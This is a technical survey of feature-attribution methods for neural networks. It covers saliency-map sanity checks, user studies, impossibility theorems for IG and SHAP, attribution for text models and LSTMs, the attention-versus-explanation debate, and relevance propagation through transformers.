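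*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finding that guided backpropagation and LRP do badly in the randomisation test but clearly beat gradients, gradient×input and IG in a deletion test. According to the paper's 2022 version, the team ran the deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scored patches with patches from a blurred copy, which keeps the colours and so looks less unnatural than static. This team, too, includes several of LRP's developers.

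Part of their explanation concerns the similarity measure. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Adebayo and colleagues used among other measures, compares two maps A and B patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random numbers every time, the covariance would be about zero and so would the similarity. A completely uninformative method would then get an ideal result. Gradient maps contain a lot of noise, so they have an advantage over smooth maps that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

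The other part concerns the order of randomisation, which starts at the top and leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one after random reweighting. In networks with skip connections, much of the signal bypasses the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated with their old values, so a faithful map need not change much.

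They accept that a map should depend on the weights, but they would use the test only as a yes-or-no check, never to rank methods. That seems right. However, the argument about lower layers doesn't fully explain guided backpropagation's result, because its maps also persisted at the last step, when no trained layer was left. Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies to that case instead.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and by randomising the layers from the bottom up. Gradient methods lost some of their advantage, as Binder and colleagues would predict, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise in the maps therefore seems to explain a small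 part of the differences between methods.

Their other version measures how evenly a map's scores spread over a histogram, before and after full randomisation, instead of comparing the maps directly. It assumes that a random network should give a more disordered map, which is questionable because a random convolutional network can still pick out edges. None of the ten methods tested scored best on every network and dataset.

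### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the results on random networks as a similar warning. It also gives a small example using BERT, a transformer that turns text into vectors. With random weights, some of BERT's activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, though a standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove this effect.

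The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. These include a network with random weights, one with a single random block, one trained on shuffled labels, and one saved halfway through training. Each tests something different. Suppose an LRP map puts 40% of its relevance on the source tag in a horse photograph. A researcher could compute the same percentage for 20 randomised copies of the network. If all 20 are lower, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, and the architecture and the picture alone are unlikely to account for the 40%. This is evidence against one alternative, but it doesn't show that the 40% is correct.

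The harder problem is that several explanations can fit equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. The paper defines the error of an explanation e as its average error over a set of questions q about the model:

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer predicted by e)]

D measures the distance between the two answers, and the explanation is identifiable if only one e has the smallest error. Suppose the model is the product f = x₁x₂ at (3, 2), the questions are how far the output falls when certain features are set to zero, and each prediction is the sum of those features' scores. If the only question is about removing both features, the output falls by 6, and any pair of scores that adds up to 6 predicts this exactly. Completeness requires only that the scores have this sum. If we add the questions about removing each feature alone, where the output also falls by 6, the only pair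 with the smallest squared error is (4, 4). Its three predictions are 4, 4 and 8, so each is off by 2.

Adding questions can thus identify the best scores while also showing how badly even those fit. Under the paper's proposal, researchers choose the questions and should state their choice explicitly. The paper develops its formal test against random networks for probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations. In that setting, the test removed some false findings and made others much smaller.

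## 2018–2024: Whether the maps help people, and what can be proved about them

Deletion and randomisation tests compare a map with the network, but they can't show whether anyone can use the map. Several groups have tested this in controlled studies, and others have asked what even a perfect reader could learn from the scores.

### Looking for faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Most had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs, each with the classifier's predicted breed and a gradient, SmoothGrad or IG map. They rated whether the classifier was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

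Participants firmly rejected a classifier trained on random labels, one with a randomised last layer, and a normal one applied to breeds it had never seen. Their usual reason was that the breed names were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. Another fault was a better test of the maps. In this classifier's training photographs each breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees, and the test photographs had the same backgrounds, so the breed names would have given little away. The average ratings were:

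| Map | Normal classifier | Background fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| IG | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps. That seems slightly too strong for gradient and SmoothGrad maps, where participants rated the faulty classifier more than 1.5 points lower than the normal one, although some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients maps, they rated the faulty classifier slightly higher than the normal one. Everyone saw a map, so the study didn't test how people would have rated the classifiers without one.

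People who know dogs can check a breed name for themselves, and Adebayo and colleagues accept that participants might rely more on maps in an unfamiliar task. But maps may be little help in detecting some faults. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) recreated the label fault using a trained program instead of participants. The program detected the fault with over 95% accuracy from the classifier's predictions, but only 50–65% from saliency maps.

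### Shortcuts nobody suspects

A shortcut is easier to find in a map if you already know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, repeated the rating task with 200 participants and warned only one group that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue. Both groups gave a classifier with such a shortcut a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation, and 3, the middle of the scale, when they saw SmoothGrad maps. Only warned participants using TCAV clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

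The same study trained classifiers to estimate age from X-rays of hands, with a hospital tag added to the images of the youngest group. Classifiers that relied on the tag produced maps with a structural similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map of the tag alone. But a normal classifier that ignored the tag also produced maps with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so a map can highlight the tag even when the classifier doesn't use it. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, no method revealed it reliably, even though the researchers knew it was there.

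Adebayo and colleagues advise users to compute the map for an image that contains the suspected cue, and for the class associated with that cue. The source tag that LRP exposed was common in the horse photographs, so anyone browsing the maps would soon have found it, but a rarer cue would be much easier to miss.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps often contain information about shortcuts that people can't see. They also questioned the similarity scores. In a toy example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, while ideal maps scored 1.

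For their own test, they trained 100 image classifiers with a shortcut and 100 without, on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained another network to identify, from a single heat map, which kind of classifier had produced it. It was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. On pictures from the affected class that did not contain the shortcut, it was still right 84–90% of the time. But this network was trained on maps from classifiers with the same known shortcut, and a developer looking for an unknown one has no such examples.

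### Checking the classifier's answers

A more everyday use of a map is to help someone decide whether to believe a particular answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay participants a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Most participants also saw one of four aids:

- a Grad-CAM map
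- an extremal perturbation map, which marks a small set of pixels chosen to give the predicted class the highest score
- a map of the most eye-catching object, from a program that does not use the classifier at all
- the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class, as measured by the network's own features

The main study excluded plain gradients, IG and SHAP because, in a pilot, their maps were too noisy to be useful. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

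| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Similar photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

None of the maps made a significant difference on ImageNet. On dog breeds, people were significantly worse at judging the classifier's labels when shown extremal perturbation maps or similar photographs. These results are averages over a deliberately hard set, in which a third of the photographs contained tiny changes designed to fool the network and another third were unaltered photographs that it had mislabeled. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was on dogs. People shown an explanation tended to accept the classifier's label, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong.

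Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for ordinary photographs in their natural proportions, where the maps looked better. On ImageNet, accepting every label above a fixed confidence gave 80.79% correct decisions. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.79%, and people who also saw maps reached up to 88.77%. The map that ignored the classifier helped about as much as the others, so the gain probably came from drawing attention to the object and had little to do with how the network worked. On ordinary dog photographs, people with maps did worse than the fixed confidence rule.

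The study then compared the team's accuracy on each image with three common automatic scores of how well a map overlaps a box drawn around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in every other case. These scores measure plausibility, so a deletion test might still predict usefulness better.

### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found two tasks in which maps clearly helped. Their 1,150 participants had to learn to predict a classifier's answers, right or wrong. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, its maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps, so the maps could help only by teaching them a rule.

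The tasks were telling huskies from wolves with a classifier that used the background, telling two plant families apart by their leaves, and telling kit foxes from red foxes with an ImageNet classifier that was wrong on half of the chosen photographs. The score below is accuracy with maps divided by accuracy without them, combined over the sessions, so 1 means the maps gave no benefit.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
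|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| IG | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant benefit. After the last session, people trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people trained without maps. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and IG helped significantly on leaves, but no method helped on foxes. In the 2020 dog study, a background shortcut had left many participants undecided, perhaps because they could rate a classifier without working out its rule.

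Colin and colleagues did use a deletion test, and it didn't predict usefulness either. If anything, the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. They favor the explanation that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A reader who sees a highlighted ear can't tell whether its pointed shape or its width mattered. The maps in their data helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. With only three tasks, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the poor results on dog breeds, which differ in the details of the same body parts, and the good results with snow.

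### An impossibility theorem

People can miss information that a map contains, but for some questions the scores don't contain the answer. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this for a family of methods that includes IG and SHAP.

Two functions of a single feature show the idea:

f(x) = x

h(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and 2 − x after that

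The functions f and h are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, but h climbs to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls back. IG gives f a score of 1. It gives h the same score, because h's average gradient is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1. Yet if both lines continue a little past 1, a small increase in x raises f and lowers h, so a positive score doesn't show whether increasing x would raise the output.

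Any complete method has this problem, because when there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. The gradient at x = 1 does distinguish the two functions, since it is 1 for f and −1 for h.

The theorem covers models with many features. It fixes an input x, a feature j, a distance δ and a baseline, which can be one point or a distribution. The user wants to know which of two behaviours, g₀ or g₁, the output shows as feature j varies within δ of its current value. For example, g₀ could be rising and g₁ falling. The user sees only the attribution scores at x. The conditions are:

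- The method is complete, so the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear in a narrow sense. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- Feature j can take every value in some open interval that contains the whole range xⱼ ± δ, and the baseline has a positive probability of lying in that interval but outside the range.
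- For both g₀ and g₁, the class of possible models contains every function that equals g whenever feature j is in the range, whatever the other features are, and that is continuous and made of two linear pieces elsewhere.

Large enough ReLU networks meet the last condition if g₀ and g₁ are themselves made of linear pieces. Under these conditions, every rule for guessing the behaviour from the scores satisfies

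specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of answering correctly over all models in the class that follow g₀, and sensitivity is the corresponding probability for models that follow g₁. The two add up to 1 for a coin toss (0.5 + 0.5) and for always answering g₀ (1 + 0). No rule can beat guessing in this worst-case sense.

The proof builds two models with identical scores, one following g₀ near x and the other following g₁, so a rule that uses only the scores cannot tell them apart. Both models depend only on feature j. The first two conditions therefore fix that feature's score at the model's output at x minus its average output over the baseline, and all other scores are zero. Further from x, each model's values are free, so they can be raised or lowered to give feature j any chosen score, the same in both models.

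A score of zero is also weak evidence that a feature has no effect. If a function rises from its baseline value and has returned to it at the input, the score is zero, even if the function is falling steeply there. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an entry criterion had no effect on the survival measure, a conclusion the scores alone can't support.

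### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns changes near the input, whereas a score of 1 for h correctly measures how much the output differs between the baseline and the input. That comparison may be more useful to a user who wants to know what happens when someone removes a hospital tag entirely.

The theorem does not make the gradient reliable in general either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can show whether a model responds to a feature if the changes are small enough, but it can fail for larger changes. At x = 0.79 the gradient of h is 1.5, yet increasing x by 0.1 lowers the output from 1.185 to 1.11.

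Another objection is that trained networks may be far less varied than the class of models in the theorem. If the model is known to be linear, all the common methods identify its behaviour correctly. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes a similar point about SHAP. For a model with ten features, the SHAP scores and the output give ten equations for 1,023 unknown averages (one for each non-empty set of features). A very flexible model can satisfy these equations and still fit almost any data, but the equations may rule out many possibilities for a simpler class of models.

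Bilodeau and colleagues reply that a limit on steepness isn't enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. They also examine the simple functions axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The score at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for baselines where the average of xⁿ is between ½ and 1.

Their experiments tested the objection on trained networks. Using five tabular datasets and three image datasets, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted how the output responded. SHAP and IG were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for slightly altered inputs, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing. This is fairly strong evidence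 against using IG or SHAP to predict how the output responds to such changes, at least in small networks. It is weaker evidence about how people use heat maps, because each image feature was a single pixel and people look at regions.

Correlated features cause a separate problem that restricting the class of models would not solve. If two thermometers in the same room always agree, two equally accurate models can each use a different one. A faithful ranking of the features must then change when one model replaces the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated in this way.

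The most practical reply is to test the question directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries n random values of a feature to find out whether the output responds to it. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a response of at least ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the model's greatest steepness and δ is the width of the range. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%.

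The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A developer can't test every group of pixels in a photograph this way, so they have to pick a few candidates first. A heat map can help identify them, as it did for the tag on the horse photographs.

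## 2016–2023: From pixels to words

Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so researchers who applied attribution methods to text took the gradient with respect to a word's embedding. This gradient is easy to compute, but it describes the effect of small movements through a space in which only isolated points correspond to words.

### One score per word

The two usual ways of combining an embedding's dimensions into one score, gradient×input and the length of the gradient, can give very different results. For a word with embedding (2, −1) and gradient (0.5, 1), gradient×input gives 1 − 1 = 0, while the length is about 1.12. The word would be blank in a heat map of gradient×input but could be the brightest in the sentence in a heat map of gradient length.

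In a linear model both scores are correct. Replacing the embedding with zeros would not change the output, because the contributions of its two dimensions cancel. Replacing the word with one whose embedding is (1, 1) would raise the output by 0.5 × (1 − 2) + 1 × (1 + 1) = 1.5. The output therefore depends on which word is used, even though this word contributes nothing compared with a vector of zeros.

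One practical advantage of adding up the numbers, rather than taking their length, is that a method's scores for words sum to the target score whenever its scores for single numbers do.

### Gradient maps for sentences

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, avoided the choice by plotting the size of the gradient for each of the 60 numbers that represent a word. They studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a vector called the hidden state. One was an LSTM, which has a separate memory and uses gates, numbers between 0 and 1, to control how much enters and leaves it. The networks rated sentences from film reviews on a scale from very negative to very positive.

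For "I hate the movie", every network had its largest gradients at "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had large gradients only in the second clause, yet it correctly rated the sentence very negative. It rated the second clause alone positive, so the first clause must have made the full sentence's rating negative. Li and colleagues present this as a limitation of first derivatives, but the gradients may still have measured sensitivity correctly, as they did for the empty street in the scooter photograph.

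They also trained a network to repeat its input sentence word by word. When it produced "hate", the gradients were largest around "hate" in the input. When it reached "boring", near the end, the gradients were larger for "plot" and "is", the words it had just produced, than for "boring" in the input. This was an early sign of the difficulty that the generated prefix later caused.

### Relevance through gates

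LRP needed a new rule for LSTMs, because its existing rules divide relevance among the terms of a sum and gates multiply. An LSTM updates its memory c at step t by

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

where f and i are gates and g is the new content. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving the gate no relevance and the other factor all of it. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. Suppose the old memory is 2 with a gate of 0.9, and the new content is 0.8 with a gate of 0.25. The new memory is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. If its relevance is also 2, the old memory gets 1.8 and the new content gets 0.2. A wider gate would have given the new content more.

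*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) describes the same choice as treating gates as weights that change at every step. The drawback is that a word gets no credit for opening or closing a gate, which is one way a network could handle negation. The negations still received sensible scores. With "very negative" as the target, "n't" had a negative score before "waste" and a positive one before "worth".

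Arras and colleagues compared LRP with squared gradients, which can't distinguish words that support a class from words that count against it. For the class "very positive", the highest-scoring words under squared gradients included "broken-down" and "mournfully", whereas those under LRP included "funnier" and "charm".

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) then introduced a stricter test. Small LSTMs were given a sequence of numbers and had to add or subtract two marked ones, so only those two should get relevance. The table gives the percentage of relevance that those two numbers received. The last column measures the fall in accuracy after deleting up to three words from film-review sentences that the network had classified correctly. It is scaled so that 0 is the fall for a random ranking of the words and 100 is the fall for a ranking by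 leave-one-out on the class probability.

| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Word deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 99.7 | 98.3 | 66 |
| Leave-one-out on the logit | 99.8 | 25.4 | 96 |
| LRP, nothing to the gate | 99.95 | 99.3 | 97 |
| LRP, half to the gate | 54.1 | 42.3 | −3 |
| LRP, in proportion to the two values | 18.1 | 15.0 | 15 |

Leave-one-out did badly at subtraction, probably because the LSTMs had been trained only on inputs with two marked numbers and handled a missing one poorly. LRP and gradient×input also differed from each other on real sentences, since LSTMs, unlike plain ReLU networks, multiply signals together and use S-shaped activation functions.

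The arithmetic test is good evidence for the gate rule because the right answer is known, but it is weaker evidence about language, where a word's meaning can depend on many other words.

### Integrated gradients on questions and translations

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also applied IG to two text models, one of which classified questions by the type of answer they require. Sensible cues received high scores, such as "how many" and "total number" for numeric answers. The scores also showed that the classifier used "charles" as a cue for a yes/no answer in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley. Replacing the name and rerunning the classifier would test this directly.

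The other model translated English into German, and IG explained the probability of each output token separately. For "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren", most of the score for "und" went to "and", and most of the score for "Morgen" went to "morning". Explaining a long translation this way takes a lot of computation, because each output token needs its own integral of 100 to 1,000 steps.

### A baseline for text

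Both text models used an all-zero embedding vector as the baseline. Training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the paper reasoned that a zero vector should represent no importance. But *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also notes that this vector, unlike a black image, is not a valid input.

Another option is the padding token, which programs add to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that training does not adjust this token's embedding, which could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. He prefers the mask token. Models such as BERT learn by filling in words that this token has replaced, so they have been trained with it standing for a missing word. Models trained only to predict the next token, such as GPT-2, usually have no mask token, so he uses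 padding for them.

### Paths between words

Even when the baseline is valid, the path from it to the input may not be. For example, the point halfway from (0, 0) to a word at (2, −1) is (1, −0.5), where there is probably no word. IG averages the model's gradients at such points, although the model never processed them in training.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes close to real words:

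1. Start at the word's embedding and choose a nearby word from the vocabulary.
2. Keep each number of the nearby word's embedding that lies between the starting word's value and the baseline's.
3. Replace every other number with the starting word's value, moved slightly towards the baseline.
4. Use the result as the next point on the path, and repeat from the nearby word.

Suppose the nearby word is at (1.5, −1.2) and the path has ten steps. The 1.5 is between 2 and 0, so it stays. The −1.2 is not between −1 and 0, so the method replaces it with −1 + 0.1 = −0.9. The next point is (1.5, −0.9), which is close to a word's position but doesn't match it exactly.

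Sanyal and Ren tested this on three models related to BERT and three collections of film reviews, with padding as the baseline. Their method beat IG and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. In one combination, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227. But choosing words at random from the whole vocabulary also beat IG, and on two of the three collections it produced most of the improvement. People preferred the new maps as justifications for the predictions, but this is evidence only that the maps are plausible.

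The bent path makes the integral harder to compute, because adding steps lengthens the path instead of making it finer. Sanyal and Ren therefore insert midpoints between neighbouring points. This brought the sum of the scores closer to the change in output but slightly worsened the deletion results. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and then finds the word nearest to each point.

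Enguehard sees a different problem. IG fades all the words at once, so the sentences along the path may mean something else or nothing. His sequential method fades one word i at a time and leaves the others intact. The baseline x̄ⁱ is the original sentence with only word i masked, and the scores of that word's numbers add up to

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

Each word's attribution therefore satisfies its own form of completeness, but the attributions no longer sum to the difference between the model's output for the sentence and its output for a fully masked one.

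The table compares the methods on one collection of reviews. It shows how much the predicted class's probability falls, on average, when the top-ranked fifth of the words is deleted, so higher values are better.

| Model | Baseline | IG | Discretized IG | Sequential IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | padding | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 |
| DistilBERT | mask | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | padding | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 |
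| RoBERTa | mask | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| BERT | padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| BERT | mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

With the mask token as the baseline, plain IG beat discretized IG on this measure in all nine combinations of model and dataset, so a better baseline helped more than staying close to real words. Enguehard takes this as evidence that the gaps between words are not the main problem.

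Sequential IG did best in seven of the nine, but there may be a simpler explanation than better gradients. The right-hand side of its equation is leave-one-out, with the mask token in place of the word. Apart from numerical error and a final rescaling, the integral gives each word the score that a single extra run of the model would have given it. This makes it less surprising that the method does well when the test also removes words. The integral is also slow to compute, and scoring 2,000 long reviews took about five days for BERT. Unlike leave-one-out, it gives a score for each number in the embedding, but the method then adds these scores together.

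Straight paths from a zero baseline are still in use. Nguyen applied one to the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B, whose output jumps when it switches between subnetworks along the path. With 200 steps, the sum of the attribution scores differed from the change in the target score by a median of 47%. Keeping the choice of subnetworks fixed along the path reduced this error to 17%. Even with the larger error, the rankings beat random ones in a deletion test for 91% of output tokens, so a ranking can still be useful when the gap in completeness is large.

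### Deleting the unimportant words

Most deletion tests remove the highest-scored words. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) instead removed the lowest-scored word, recomputed the scores, and repeated this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They scored words by gradient×input, which picked the same words as leaving out each word in turn and measuring the effect.

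One model answered questions about a paragraph by selecting a passage from it. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly chose "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the procedure reduced the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

This was typical of the model's questions, which shrank to 2.3 words on average, with the paragraph left unchanged. People scored 32 on a standard measure of answer accuracy with the shortened questions and 81 with the full ones. They had almost no preference between the shortened questions and ones cut at random to the same length.

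Feng and colleagues mainly blame the models, rather than the attribution method, for importance scores that look wrong. In a question about where the Broncos practised, "Broncos" had the lowest score, even though the paragraph named a different place for the other team. Deleting the word barely changed the model's confidence, so the low score was accurate. The model had never been trained to be less confident when a question was incomplete.

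To test this explanation, they trained the models further to give uncertain answers to the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal questions did not fall, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". Human scores on the shortened questions rose from 32 to 52. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

A second cause is that the scores themselves can change abruptly. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after a single unimportant word was removed. A heat map of the full question doesn't show this instability. The words left after the deletions don't explain the original prediction either. "Did" was enough to produce the answer, but the model may have used other words when they were present.

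### The dispute over attention weights

Many researchers read a model's attention weights instead of using attribution methods. In the recurrent networks of the time, attention computed one weight per word, and the output depended on the weighted average of the hidden states. Researchers could plot these weights as a heat map without extra computation.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. The rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for a task with newsgroup posts. Leave-one-out scores agreed better with gradients than with attention weights.

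The correlation between attention weights and gradients was much higher, about 0.65 for film reviews, in a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging. This is partly a result of how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so each word's gradient in the simpler network contains its attention weight as a factor. The link is weaker in a recurrent network, where each hidden state also contains information from other words.

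They then changed the attention weights of trained networks. In one negative review, the largest weight was on "waste", but other weights that favoured words such as "was" gave practically the same prediction. As Chaszczewicz recounts, even shuffling the weights at random often changed little. This can happen if, for example, the hidden states at three positions would each give a score of 0.9 on their own, because every weighted average of them then also gives 0.9.

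Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument based on alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, and nobody had shown that a trained network would compute the alternatives. They also argued that attention can be one explanation among several.

On two news datasets, networks forced to weight all words equally did almost as well as normal ones, so the weights hardly mattered and these tasks were poor tests. On the remaining tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the weights from a trained LSTM on a simple network that processes each word without its context. They did the same with weights from an "adversary", a complete network trained to make similar predictions with different attention. The table gives the simple network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

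| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights helped on every task, and the adversary's were clearly worse on three of the four, so the original weights are not arbitrary. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same adversarial training failed to produce weights that differed from the originals.

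These results show that attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task. The weights don't show how much each word contributed to a particular prediction, and the case for attribution methods seems stronger for that purpose. In an LSTM with attention, a word can also affect the output through the memory and the hidden state, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* pointed out in 2017, and the weights don't capture either route. Arras and colleagues add that LRP takes all the layers into account and explains a chosen class. An attention weight is the same for every class, and because it can't be negative, it can't show that a word counted against the prediction. Bastings and Filippova made the broader case for attribution methods in 2020.

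This doesn't make gradients a reliable standard for judging attention. Jain and Wallace considered gradients and leave-one-out insufficient as explanations, and low agreement between two imperfect measures doesn't show which one is wrong. Their networks also had only one attention layer. Transformers have attention in every layer, so LRP needed new rules to pass relevance through attention.

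## 2019–2026: Relevance propagation through transformers

LRP's basic rule divides relevance among the terms of a weighted sum, but three operations in a transformer don't fit it. Attention multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input. Softmax, which produces those weights, combines its inputs nonlinearly. Normalisation layers divide a vector by its size to keep the numbers in a convenient range. Gradient×input can still be computed for a transformer, but its scores no longer add up to the output. Researchers disagree about how relevance should pass through attention.

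### Where conservation fails

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head turns every token's vector into three others, called the query, the key and the value. To update one position, the head compares that position's query q with the keys k and uses the results to weight the values v:

zᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d, a = softmax(z), o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in a key. In a toy head, every vector is a single number and the query is 1. Token A has a key of 1.1 and a value of 4, and token B has zero for both. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3. Gradient×input assigns 3 to A's value, which is already the whole output. It also assigns 0.8 each to A's key and to the query, because raising either would shift more weight to A, and this brings the total to 4.6.

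Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the size of this error. The total at a head's inputs equals the relevance of its outputs plus an extra term:

2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(z, v) · ∂f/∂oⱼ

Covⱼ is the covariance between the logits z and the values, calculated with the attention weights at position j. In the toy head it is 0.8. Since the extra term can have either sign, gradient×input overstates some heads and understates others.

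Normalisation causes a more drastic failure. Suppose a layer ignores scale, so that f(cx) = f(x) for every positive number c. As a function of c, the left side is constant, so its slope is zero. By the chain rule, the slope at c = 1 is

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0

This sum is the total of the gradient×input scores, so the scores cancel exactly, however large the output. For example, suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8), and the target score is 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 2. The gradient of the target score at the input is (0.16, −0.12), so the gradient×input scores are 0.48 and −0.48.

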